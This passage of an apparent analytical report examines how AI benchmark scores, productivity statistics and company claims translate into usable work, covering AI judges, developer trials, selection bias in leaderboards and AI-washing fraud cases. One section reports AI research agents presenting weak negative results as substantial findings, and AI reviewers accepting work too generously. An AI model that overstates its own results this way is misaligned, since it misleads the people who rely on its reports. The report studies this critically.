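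Better models account for only part of the rise since launch. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that developed the index with Scale, reports that the three newest models ran with stronger harnesses, in which a separate critic agent inspected the work and sent it back for revision. The spending limit per project also rose, from $30 at launch to $50 for the newer models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run.

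The Center also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. It tuned the judge on four earlier agents until it accepted about 3% of their projects, as people had. On newer models the judge was far too generous:

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The factor for converting the judge's score to human acceptance was about 1 for the older models, 0.35 for GPT-5.5 and 0.44 for Opus 4.8. A correction that works for one generation of models can therefore fail badly on the next. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for comparing them. One architectural project shows how the judge can go wrong. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. To notice the difference, a judge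 has to open the 3D file in the right program and look at it, which current agents do poorly.

Time horizons don't apply to this index, because the success rate doesn't fall as projects get longer. The kind of work matters more than its length. Agents finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they can't reliably transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. Applying METR's curve for software to a design studio's projects would be a mistake.

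AI looks much closer to professional standards on GDPval, OpenAI's test of office tasks from a range of occupations, than on the Remote Labor Index, which tests freelance projects. When OpenAI introduced GDPval in 2025, experts rated the best model's work at least as good as a professional's on nearly half of the tasks. The best agent on the Remote Labor Index scored 2.5% at launch. The difference more likely comes from the work itself than from the grading, since both tests use human judges to compare the model's work with a professional's. A model can produce a memo or a spreadsheet mostly by writing, while a freelance project may need a video, a 3D model and several drawings that are all consistent with one another.

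In a review for Epoch AI, *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to go along with real usefulness, but argue that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole job. In an ordinary job, somebody first has to work out what the task is. GDPval is therefore reasonable evidence of how AI would perform as an assistant who receives clear written assignments, and the Remote Labor Index of how it would perform as a contractor who has to deliver a finished product.

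The Center for AI Safety notes that GDPval's automatic grader agrees with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agree with each other. But when few projects pass, agreement can be high despite a large bias. For example, a judge that accepts 19% of projects when people accept 8% can still agree with them on almost 90%.

### Two rejected research papers

Research is harder to check automatically because part of the work is deciding what would count as a good answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central question of each of two unpublished papers, then asked researchers who had written the papers to grade the results. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't have seen the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same questions. One paper was about the personas that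 language models adopt. The other sought a way to detect when the input to a model for tabular data no longer fits the model's assumptions.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 for six days, with $3,000 for model use and access to chips for experiments. The goal was a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, the graders gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

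The agents did all the engineering themselves. They fixed broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. The graders found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents dropped those hypotheses after small tests on made-up or hand-picked data, then presented the weak negative results as substantial findings. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, and neither agent spent half of its $3,000 budget.

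The agents' AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human graders. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to start again. The AI reviewers never accepted a draft, but they usually returned a "weak reject" where the human experts saw no case for acceptance, so they were too generous as well.

Kirgis and colleagues list several reasons for caution. Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the core team already doubted that AI would soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which could have affected how they designed the study and read the results. The researchers also reran one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw mostly the same failures, which makes it less likely that a poor harness caused them.

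The study also lacks a human baseline like METR's 68%, because nobody gave the graders a human paper under the same conditions. Human papers often do badly in a second review. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. But such disagreement matters most for borderline papers, and scores of 1 and 2 from confident graders are not borderline.

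These results are compatible with the study in which Anthropic's agents beat human ideas for correcting known misbehavior in language models, because those agents had a score to improve and could try again after every result. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues were given a question and had to judge for themselves whether they had answered it.

### Have newer models narrowed the gap?

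The amount of acceptable AI work has clearly grown. On the Remote Labor Index, the best automation rate rose more than sixfold in under a year, even if better harnesses account for part of that. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found gradual improvement across a broad range of work, based on more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers on over 6,000 text tasks.

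It is less clear that acceptance is catching up with automatic scores. In METR's maintainer study, normalized acceptance rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic score. METR calls this weak evidence, and the difference mostly disappears when only the best model at each date is included. On the Remote Labor Index, the gap widened because the AI judge overestimated newer models much more than older ones.

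The newest model METR tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which several generations have since replaced. In The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, Joel Becker, one of the study's researchers, argues that if capabilities double every three to six months, even a tenfold gap closes quickly. At that rate, the accepted horizon would take roughly 8 to 16 months to grow from Sonnet 4.5's 8 minutes to the 50 minutes measured by tests. By then the horizon measured by tests would have grown too. Someone who discounts an old score may therefore soon be too pessimistic about current models, though the newest score would still need a discount.

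The newest models aren't yet dependable on hard, unfamiliar work. *ChiProgramBench* (2026) asks agents to rebuild a circuit after experimenting on its pins. Each agent had two attempts at each of 18 tasks. GPT-6 Astra passed both attempts on five tasks without guidance about the circuit's function and on seven with it. Claude Opus 5.5 passed both on six tasks with or without guidance. Guidance reduced the average difference between Claude's two scores on the same task from 16 points to 7, so some of the inconsistency came from what the agent had to guess. Two weaker models had small differences only because they scored near zero on both attempts.

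Neither the Remote Labor Index scores nor the two rejected papers include Astra or Opus 5.5. Repeating METR's study with these models, and letting them revise their patches in response to a maintainer's comments, would show how much of the 24-point gap came from older models and how much from allowing only one attempt.

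## AI-written code, productivity and final output

If a maintainer accepts a patch, that one piece of work is usable. Employers and forecasters also want to know how much more a whole team gets done with AI. Most of the figures they see come from software development, where almost every change is recorded.

These figures measure four different things. Activity is the amount of material people produce, such as lines of code or pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base). Task speed is how much faster someone completes a given task. Finished output is what reaches users, such as a new version of an app, and value is what that output is worth. Anthropic gives the example of a developer who writes ten pull requests in a day with Claude, of which nine are minor documentation updates and one is a critical change to infrastructure. The number of pull requests is a poor measure of the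 value of that day's work.

METR (2026) shows how far the measures can diverge even when nobody wastes time. In its example, an engineer splits an eight-hour day evenly between documents, which take one hour each, and pull requests, which take five. The value of the day is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests. AI then cuts the time per pull request to one hour, and the engineer still splits the day evenly.

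| Measure | Increase with AI |
|---|---|
| Pull requests written per day | 5 times |
| Speed on the new mix of tasks | 3 times |
| Value of the day's work | 2.2 times |
| Speed on the old mix of tasks | 1.7 times |

The new day's work, four documents and four pull requests, takes eight hours with AI and would have taken 24 without it, a speedup of 3. The old day's work now takes 4.8 hours instead of eight, a speedup of 1.7. METR shows that for someone who divides their time sensibly, the gain in value should lie between these two speedups.

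### The bottleneck formula

If AI speeds up one part of a job and leaves the rest alone, the rest limits the gain. Let s be the share of working time that the faster part took before AI, and k the number of times faster it has become:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k)

The denominator is the time the same job takes now, as a fraction of its old time. If AI makes 25% of the work five times faster, the job takes 0.75 + 0.05 = 0.8 of its old time, so the overall speedup is 1.25. Even if that quarter of the work took no time at all, the speedup would only be 1.33. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026), a draft by a METR researcher, uses the same figures to examine an Anthropic estimate of Claude's effect on productivity.

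The coding share used in Amdahl's law has to be the share of working time spent on coding before AI. Suppose a researcher now spends four hours coding with an agent, at four times the old speed, and four hours in meetings. Using 50% as the share gives a speedup of 1.6. But the same work would have taken 20 hours without AI, so the speedup for that day's work is 2.5. Even that figure may overstate the benefit, because the 20 hours include 16 hours of coding that the researcher might not have chosen to do without AI.

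The formula also assumes that the mix of work stays fixed, so that every pull request still comes with the same amount of planning, review and meetings. In practice, people do more of whatever has become cheap. Economists measure how strongly they shift with the elasticity of substitution, ε (epsilon). Cunningham gives the general formula:

overall gain = ((1 − s) + s × k^(ε−1))^(1 ÷ (ε−1))

With s at 25% and k at 5, the results are:

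| Elasticity | How people respond | Gain in output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | They keep the mix of work fixed | 1.25 times |
| 0.5 | They do more of the faster work, but in less time than before | 1.35 times |
| 1 | They divide their time as before | 1.5 times |
| 2 | They spend more of their time on the faster work | 2 times |
| Unlimited | They do only the faster work | 5 times |

At an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula becomes kˢ. The bottleneck formula is therefore the lowest estimate for people who use their time well.

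The shift also makes figures for speed and activity exaggerate the gain. Cunningham imagines spending five minutes a day on literature reviews that would have taken him eight hours without ChatGPT. He would seem to do 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day, but he would never have spent a whole day on those reviews. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it take so little time. If a Cadillac cost as little as a Toyota, many people would drive one, but they wouldn't be richer by the difference between the two cars' old prices.

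### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of a gain in coding carries through to the finished product. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and used Microsoft's records to see when each began using AI tools. They compared each developer with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many people who appear not to use AI today may use it privately.

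Their estimates for developers who adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, shrink at each stage:

| What the study counts | Level after adoption, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%, so using the rise in commits to estimate the rise in releases would overstate it sixfold. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and human effort at the next. This is close to the bottleneck formula, which assumes that the two are needed in fixed proportions. People still have to review the code and decide when a product is ready.

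A count of releases may understate the gain, because a release with twice as many new features still counts once. The study also relies mostly on public projects and leaves out software that companies build for internal use. But Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern in four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them, and the data can't distinguish these explanations.

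### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what followed, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. By April 2026 the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2.

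He and colleagues attribute only part of the increase to AI. They compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and used coworkers' output in the same month to remove changes that affected everyone. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46. Output rose about 12% when developers started using AI, and most of the remaining gain came as they used it more.

Productive developers may use AI more because they have more to do, which would make the 1.46 estimate too high. The monthly comparison may also remove gains from better models that reached everyone at once, which would make the estimate too low. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at about 14% and 18%, but neither result was statistically significant at the 5% level.

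Developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the public target, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and the cost per pull request rose more than tenfold.

The extra code also had to be reviewed. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and its pool of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from 19% to 84%. If these changes are all measured from the same baseline, the number of pull requests that drew a written human comment rose only about 1.7 times.

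Less human scrutiny didn't produce an obvious drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and so did the merge rate. Neither measure would detect code that works today but is hard to maintain, and the merge rate is weaker evidence of quality once reviewers approve more changes without comment.

He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry, because the company paid for unlimited AI use and had many new projects. In code repositories created since 2022, adoption raised output by 44%. In older ones, the estimated increase was 12%, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

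Public projects also show strain on reviewers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 public repositories from AI developers and other organizations with AI projects. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The share was typically lower for pull requests with such a trace, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but this gap vanished when the results were weighted by contributor. Human review declined more clearly among people who run fleets of agents, from about 50% of their pull requests in early 2024 to below 30% later.

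Reviewing AI-written code may also take longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. At He and colleagues' company, the number of rounds didn't change, but pull requests labeled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge.

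### What developers believe and what trials find

In a randomized trial, researchers decide by chance who can use AI, or on which tasks, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. METR ran one from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%, but the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster. The tools they used are now several generations old, but the trial is still good evidence that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

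METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports these changes in the time a task took with AI:

| Group | Estimated change in time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

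Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objected to posts that presented the 18% as a general productivity boost. The figure covers only ten people, and its interval includes zero. METR considers the whole data set unreliable.

The trial broke down because developers didn't want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably added to the refusals. Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Another completed none of the tasks for which METR had prohibited AI. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where developers expected AI to help most, and METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates.

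Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so they couldn't say how long a single task had taken. A trial that assigns one task at a time also may not measure what developers gain by running several agents at once.

Researchers have turned to weaker methods that don't require anyone to give up AI. METR (2026) analyzed 5,305 work sessions in which seven of its own staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken by hand, which implied that the work would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without AI. METR treats these factors as a soft upper bound on the productivity gain, because people choose tasks that suit the agent and do work they would otherwise have skipped. In one small sample, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI.

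METR also surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on which of three ways METR asked the question (METR, 2026). METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. Seven people reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two questions. METR could examine public work from two of them, and it judged both claims to be overstated.

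### Shares of AI-written code

The share of code that AI writes is a popular headline figure because it rises quickly and seems easy to understand, but it varies widely with what the publisher counts. In early 2026, Claude Code alone wrote about 4% of commits on GitHub. *Comprehension Audits* found traceable AI use in 17% of pull requests in the repositories it studied by the end of the study period. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share labeled as AI-written reached about 90%.

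Some of the growth may come from labeling. RedMonk, an industry analyst firm, points out that coding tools have begun to add their names to commits automatically, so the count can rise without any change in how people work. The count also misses code that people copy from a chatbot when it carries no such label, which is usually the case.

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognize AI-generated Python code in 30 million commits instead of relying on labels. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States and that this had raised developers' quarterly output by 3.6%. The two figures are compatible because a developer who lets AI write a function may spend much of the time saved on checking it. Their data end before 2026, and today's agents may well have a larger effect.

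### Anthropic's eightfold increase

By June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its code base, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If both figures cover the same code and Claude's share is exactly 80%, for every unit of code an engineer used to write, Claude now writes 6.4 and people write 1.6. The 80% therefore can't be the share of engineers' old work that Claude has taken over.

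Two months earlier, Anthropic had published a much more modest assessment in the system card (safety report) for its model Claude Mythos Preview. The company said the speedup from AI was "well short of" a sustained doubling in its overall pace of progress, and that the gains were mostly in engineering rather than research judgment. Yet in March, its staff had reported a median fourfold increase in their own output.

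Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues don't all agree with him, tried to reconcile the code figures with the slower overall pace. He assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI speeds up nothing else, and that the elasticity between coding and other work is 1. Then:

researcher output = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times

research and development pace = 2.8^0.55 ≈ 1.8 times

The second step is needed because progress also depends on computing power for experiments. The exponent of 0.55 is a rough estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. On these assumptions, AI would have to multiply researchers' output by about 3.5 to double the overall pace of progress.

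The bottleneck formula can't explain Anthropic's figures on its own. If AI leaves half the work untouched and the mix of tasks stays fixed, total output can at most double, and so can code. An eightfold increase in code therefore means that staff have shifted toward coding or that a line of code is worth less than it used to be. Kwa finds that the elasticity hardly matters once the eightfold increase is known, since elasticities from 0.5 to 2 give results between 2.75 and 2.91.

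The value of each line matters more. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, though this estimate is very uncertain. Dividing by that factor leaves 4.4 times as much code, which would mean about 2.1 times the researcher output and 1.5 times the overall pace. Some of the code may also be barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. He settles on about 2.5 times the researcher output, which gives roughly 1.7 times the overall pace.

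Anthropic's two claims can therefore both be true, but the system card doesn't show that the acceleration was still less than twofold by the summer. Code output per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second.

### Is the loop getting stronger?

That rapid growth is the main argument against finding the modest results reassuring. AI helps researchers build better AI, which then helps them more. Anthropic argues that this is leading toward systems that can build their own successors. He and colleagues also found that the gain from AI grew with use, from 1.5 times after three months to about 2 times after nine.

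Total progress can also accelerate while AI's contribution stays below a doubling. Kwa notes that computing power is tripling every year, which alone would raise effective research input about 1.6-fold a year. He calculates that if computing power grew eightfold over two years while researcher output reached 3.5 times its old level, AI research would move about five times as fast. AI's own contribution would reach a doubling only then.

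But the bottleneck formula suggests that faster coding won't strengthen the loop much unless AI also takes over other parts of the work. If AI speeds up a quarter of the work, going from five times faster to a thousand times faster on that quarter raises the overall speedup only from 1.25 to 1.33 times. With a fivefold speedup on half the work, the overall speedup is 1.67 times, and on 90% of the work it is 3.6 times. The important evidence is therefore about how much of the job still needs a person. The automated reviews at He and colleagues' company are a sign that AI's share of the work is growing, though reviewers there may have stopped checking things that needed checking.

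OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". *Research acceleration* defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction, while people still set the research priorities. OpenAI's target for a full automated researcher is March 2028.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the agents' successful four- to eight-hour tasks still needed human intervention. For a laboratory that wants to run such tasks unattended, the conversion factor from successful to usable is therefore below 0.5, before counting failed tasks. For a laboratory with researchers on hand, the factor could be close to 1 if they only have to answer a quick question, or much lower if they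 have to work out why an experiment went wrong. OpenAI would need to publish how long people spent on each intervention before anyone could estimate how much labor the agents save.

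## Why published figures run high, and how to estimate the correction

Most of the conversion factors measured so far are below 1, whereas random errors would put about as many above 1 as below. Published figures run high because publishers often pick the best of several results, they usually gain from a large number, and a few of them make their numbers up. An average discount can roughly correct for luck and exaggeration, but not for fabrication.

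### The best of ten

Suppose a developer trains ten equally good variants of a model, tests each one, and publishes the highest score. Each score contains some random error, which is as likely to raise the score as to lower it. Because the variants are equally good, the highest score is the one with the largest upward error. On average, it exceeds the variant's true value by 1.54 standard deviations of the measurement error. If that standard deviation is 2 points, the published score will be about 3 points too high on average.

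James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their results for equally good options with independent errors:

| Options tested | Average overestimate of the best, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |

This bias can't be negative. The chosen option scores at least as high as the option that is really best, or it wouldn't have been chosen, and its true value is at most that of the best option. So the chosen option's overestimate is at least as large as the error in the best option's score, which averages zero.

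The bias shrinks when the options really differ, because the best one then scores highest more often. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate is 0.54 instead of 0.85. Smith and Winkler originally printed 0.22 for this case, but in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) they traced the mistake to their simulation. Real differences between options therefore offer less protection than the original paper suggested. Shared errors also reduce the bias. If all ten variants take the same test and it happens to be easy, all ten scores rise together, so picking the highest doesn't increase that part of the error.

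In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of the effect on public leaderboards. They draw a random sample of a benchmark's tasks, rank the models again on that sample, and compare the winner's score on the sample with its score on the full set. They repeat this 5,000 times and scale the average excess to the benchmark's full size. On SWE-bench Verified, the software repair benchmark, two of 173 entries tied for first at 79.2%, which the correction lowers to 78.3%.

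A correction of 0.9 points is larger than seven of the 13 increases in the benchmark's top score in 2025; the median increase was 0.8 points. Xu and colleagues place 13 entries in a leading group whose order the test can't determine. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

A test of the method ranked models on half of a benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the first-place score from 2.38 points to 0.73. Keeping the questions secret doesn't reduce the inflation, because luck affects scores on a private test in the same way. Adding tasks does, but slowly, because the inflation falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tasks. Reducing it from 0.9 points to 0.3 would take about 4,500 tasks instead of 500.

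Correcting for this kind of selection changes a figure much less than correcting for the harness or the maintainers' judgment, which can halve it. Selection matters most when the claim is about who ranks first or when the test is small.

### Shrinking a result toward the average

A reader who knows that ten equally good variants took part can subtract 1.54 standard deviations. Usually the reader doesn't know, and has to use shrinkage, which pulls a noisy result toward the average for similar cases:

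estimate = w × observed result + (1 − w) × average for the class

w = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

Here τ (tau) is the standard deviation of the true values in the class, and σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the measurement error. When σ is small compared with τ, w is close to 1 and the estimate stays near the observed result, but as σ grows, w falls toward 0 and the estimate moves toward the class average.

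In *SAGE* (2026), a paper on software that searches for better-worded instructions to a language model, candidate rewordings improved results by 1.02% on average. The true effects had a standard deviation of 1.88%, and the error in measuring each was about 3.05%, so w is about 0.28. A rewording with a measured gain of 8% would therefore have an estimated true gain of 2.9%. If the test were four times as large, the error would halve, w would rise to 0.60, and the estimate would be 5.2%.

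*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) works out when shrinkage is enough to correct for selection. If a company tests many different changes and launches those that do well, shrinkage already accounts for the selection. If it tests one change many times and counts only the tests that went well, the analyst also has to model how the company chose those tests. The second case includes a developer that runs the same model five times and publishes the best run, so the reader needs to know there were five runs.

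Shrinking estimates correctly also depends on choosing the right class. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains that an analyst who assumes the true values vary more than they do will shrink too little and leave some bias. Assuming they vary less than they do leads to too much shrinkage, which hides real breakthroughs. Mudd and colleagues designed their version to shrink extreme results less, because a result many standard errors from the average is unlikely to be luck. For example, GPT-6 Astra's eightfold lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, in the same harness, is very unlikely to be measurement error.

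A simpler remedy is for the developer to pick a variant using one set of tasks and publish its score on another. The second score has no selection bias and requires no assumptions about a class, but the developer has fewer tasks for choosing the variant.

### Chatbot Arena and its critics

Chatbot Arena is a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each model, adjusted for the strength of its opponents. In 2025 there was a public dispute about selection in the leaderboard, which ranks models by these scores.

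*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that developers could test several variants of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. It counted 27 private variants from Meta before the release of Llama 4, or 43 including those on the site's separate leaderboard for images. It also found ten from Google and none from academic laboratories.

The size of the resulting increase in scores is much less clear. The paper's summary of its simulation puts the gain at about 100 points from ten variants, while the detailed account puts it at about 50 points from 20. The site's operators, now called Arena, objected that neither number came from their data. Singh and colleagues determined the result by choosing how much the simulated variants differed. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes.

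Singh and colleagues also ran a real experiment, submitting the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the two confidence intervals overlap. Both observations are correct, and together they allow a rough estimate of the bias. If the published margins are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points. Two copies of one model would then differ by 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is not unusual. But a developer who always published the better of two copies would gain about 6 points on average, and one who published the best of 27 equally good variants would gain about 22.

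Arena's figure of 11 points from 50 tests implies a standard error of about 5 points, which requires about five times as many votes. So the two sides may mostly be describing the bias at different times. A bias of 10 to 20 points at launch seems plausible for a developer that tests heavily, and it would shrink as votes come in for the released model. If Arena adds new votes to old ones, an 11-point bias after 3,000 votes falls to about 7 points after another 2,000. For developers that tested more than ten variants at once, Arena planned to label such scores "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes.

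Some of the gain from testing many variants is real. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. If the higher-scoring version was better, the test helped its developer find it. Arena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best version, and this argument holds as long as customers get the version that won.

Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the critics worked at Cohere, which submits its own models, and Arena depends on the credibility of its scores. Arena cited a testing policy it had published in March 2024 as evidence that the practice was not secret, and said any developer could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed. Singh and colleagues concluded from the pattern of submissions that only some developers knew this.

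Private testing also gives developers more of the site's questions to train on. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that the result doesn't carry over to its own leaderboard, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by an AI. The gain may well be a different size on the leaderboard, but new votes can't correct for it, because the model really is better at answering what Arena's users ask, though perhaps at little else.

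### What publishers gain

Developers train for leaderboards because they have incentives to, and the strongest is usually money. In *Was the AI in the Code, or Just in the Valuation?*, Nisli (2026) describes the AI label as a pricing mechanism that gives startups higher valuations the more they exaggerate their technology's capabilities.

Recruitment works in a similar way. Researchers want to work where they will have enough chips, and when OpenAI announced in 2023 that it would dedicate 20% of its compute to Superalignment, it also invited them to apply. Applicants couldn't have checked the figure before accepting a job.

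Regulation gives companies reasons to overstate some figures and understate others. An AI developer facing new safety rules benefits from a large safety headcount and low scores on tests of dangerous skills. A data center developer waiting for a grid connection benefits from requesting more power than it needs, because requesting too little could mean applying again later.

None of this shows that a particular figure is false. Publishers can usually get a larger number honestly by choosing a favorable definition. A chipmaker can quote peak speed with sparsity, and a company can count everyone whose work touches on safety. The right response is to convert the unit. A reader who then takes off another 30% because the publisher had a motive to report a high number has probably corrected for the same thing twice.

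How cautious a figure is also depends on where it appears, because a false statement has more serious consequences in some places than in others. SpaceX's prospectus, for which the company is legally liable, gave a more cautious figure for its Memphis sites than Musk had announced in January. On 30 October 2026, David Woodcock, enforcement director of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), warned that the agency would act where companies' disclosures about AI fell short, according to National Law Review's *SEC Again Puts Disclosures in Focus* (2026). In *SEC Warns AI Companies Over Misleading Disclosures* (2026), the law firm Gesmer Updegrove expects future cases to concern financing and infrastructure commitments more than whether a company uses AI at all. If so, figures for planned data centers may become more cautious in securities filings but stay the same in interviews.

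### Claims with nothing behind them

Some published figures are not based on any real quantity. Nate, a shopping app company, told investors that its AI completed purchases without human help 93% to 97% of the time. According to the SEC's complaint, as Nisli recounts it, contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere handled the vast majority of orders. The Department of Justice put the actual automation rate at "effectively zero percent". In April 2025, the two agencies brought civil and criminal cases against Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, who had raised more than $42 million between 2019 and 2022.

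The SEC brought no cases about AI claims in the first half of 2026, then announced three in August and September, according to Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026). One concerns Cryptoaiml, which advertised AI trading signals with 98% accuracy. In another, the startup GenesisAI settled over claims about its revenue, valuation and customers. Perera's *SEC, AI Startup Settle Action Over $5.3M Offering* (2026) reports that GenesisAI had raised more than $5.3 million.

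| Company | What it claimed | What the authorities allege | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nate | AI completed 93% to 97% of purchases | Effectively none | Charges brought in April 2025 |
| Cryptoaiml | Trading signals were 98% accurate | No real platform and no trades | SEC suit pending |
| GenesisAI | Customers were on a waitlist | The waitlist did not exist | Settled in August 2026 |

Courts have punished such claims severely when large sums disappeared. The founder of PGI Global, who raised about $198 million partly by advertising an AI trading platform that didn't exist, received a 20-year prison sentence in February 2026. The Federal Trade Commission brought more than a dozen cases over exaggerated or invented AI capabilities in 2025, according to Mondaq's *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (2026).

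These cases show why an average discount fails for fabricated claims. Someone who halved Nate's claim as a precaution would still have expected the app to handle about 48% of purchases by itself. The cases can't be used to estimate how common fabrication is, because investigators pick the ones they can prove. Most also involve small companies or outright scams, so they are a poor reference class for OpenAI or Google.

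An analyst can allow for fabrication by treating it as a separate possibility. Suppose 5% of claims are invented and deliver nothing, while the rest deliver 80% of what they promise. The average correction factor is 0.76, but almost no claim delivers 76%. An investor in 100 such companies can use the average, but an investor in only one needs to find out whether its claim is invented, and a demonstration may not settle that. According to the SEC, Nate's engineers processed orders by hand while investors watched.

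### Figures that are too low

The same habit of discounting can badly mislead a forecaster, because some published figures understate what a model can do. A benchmark score will be too low if elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability, was weak.

OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games from 13.3% to 38.3% by changing two settings in the harness. For a customer who uses those settings, the measured conversion factor from the original score is 2.9. A forecaster who had automatically halved the original score would have expected 6.7%, less than a fifth of what the model scored with those settings.

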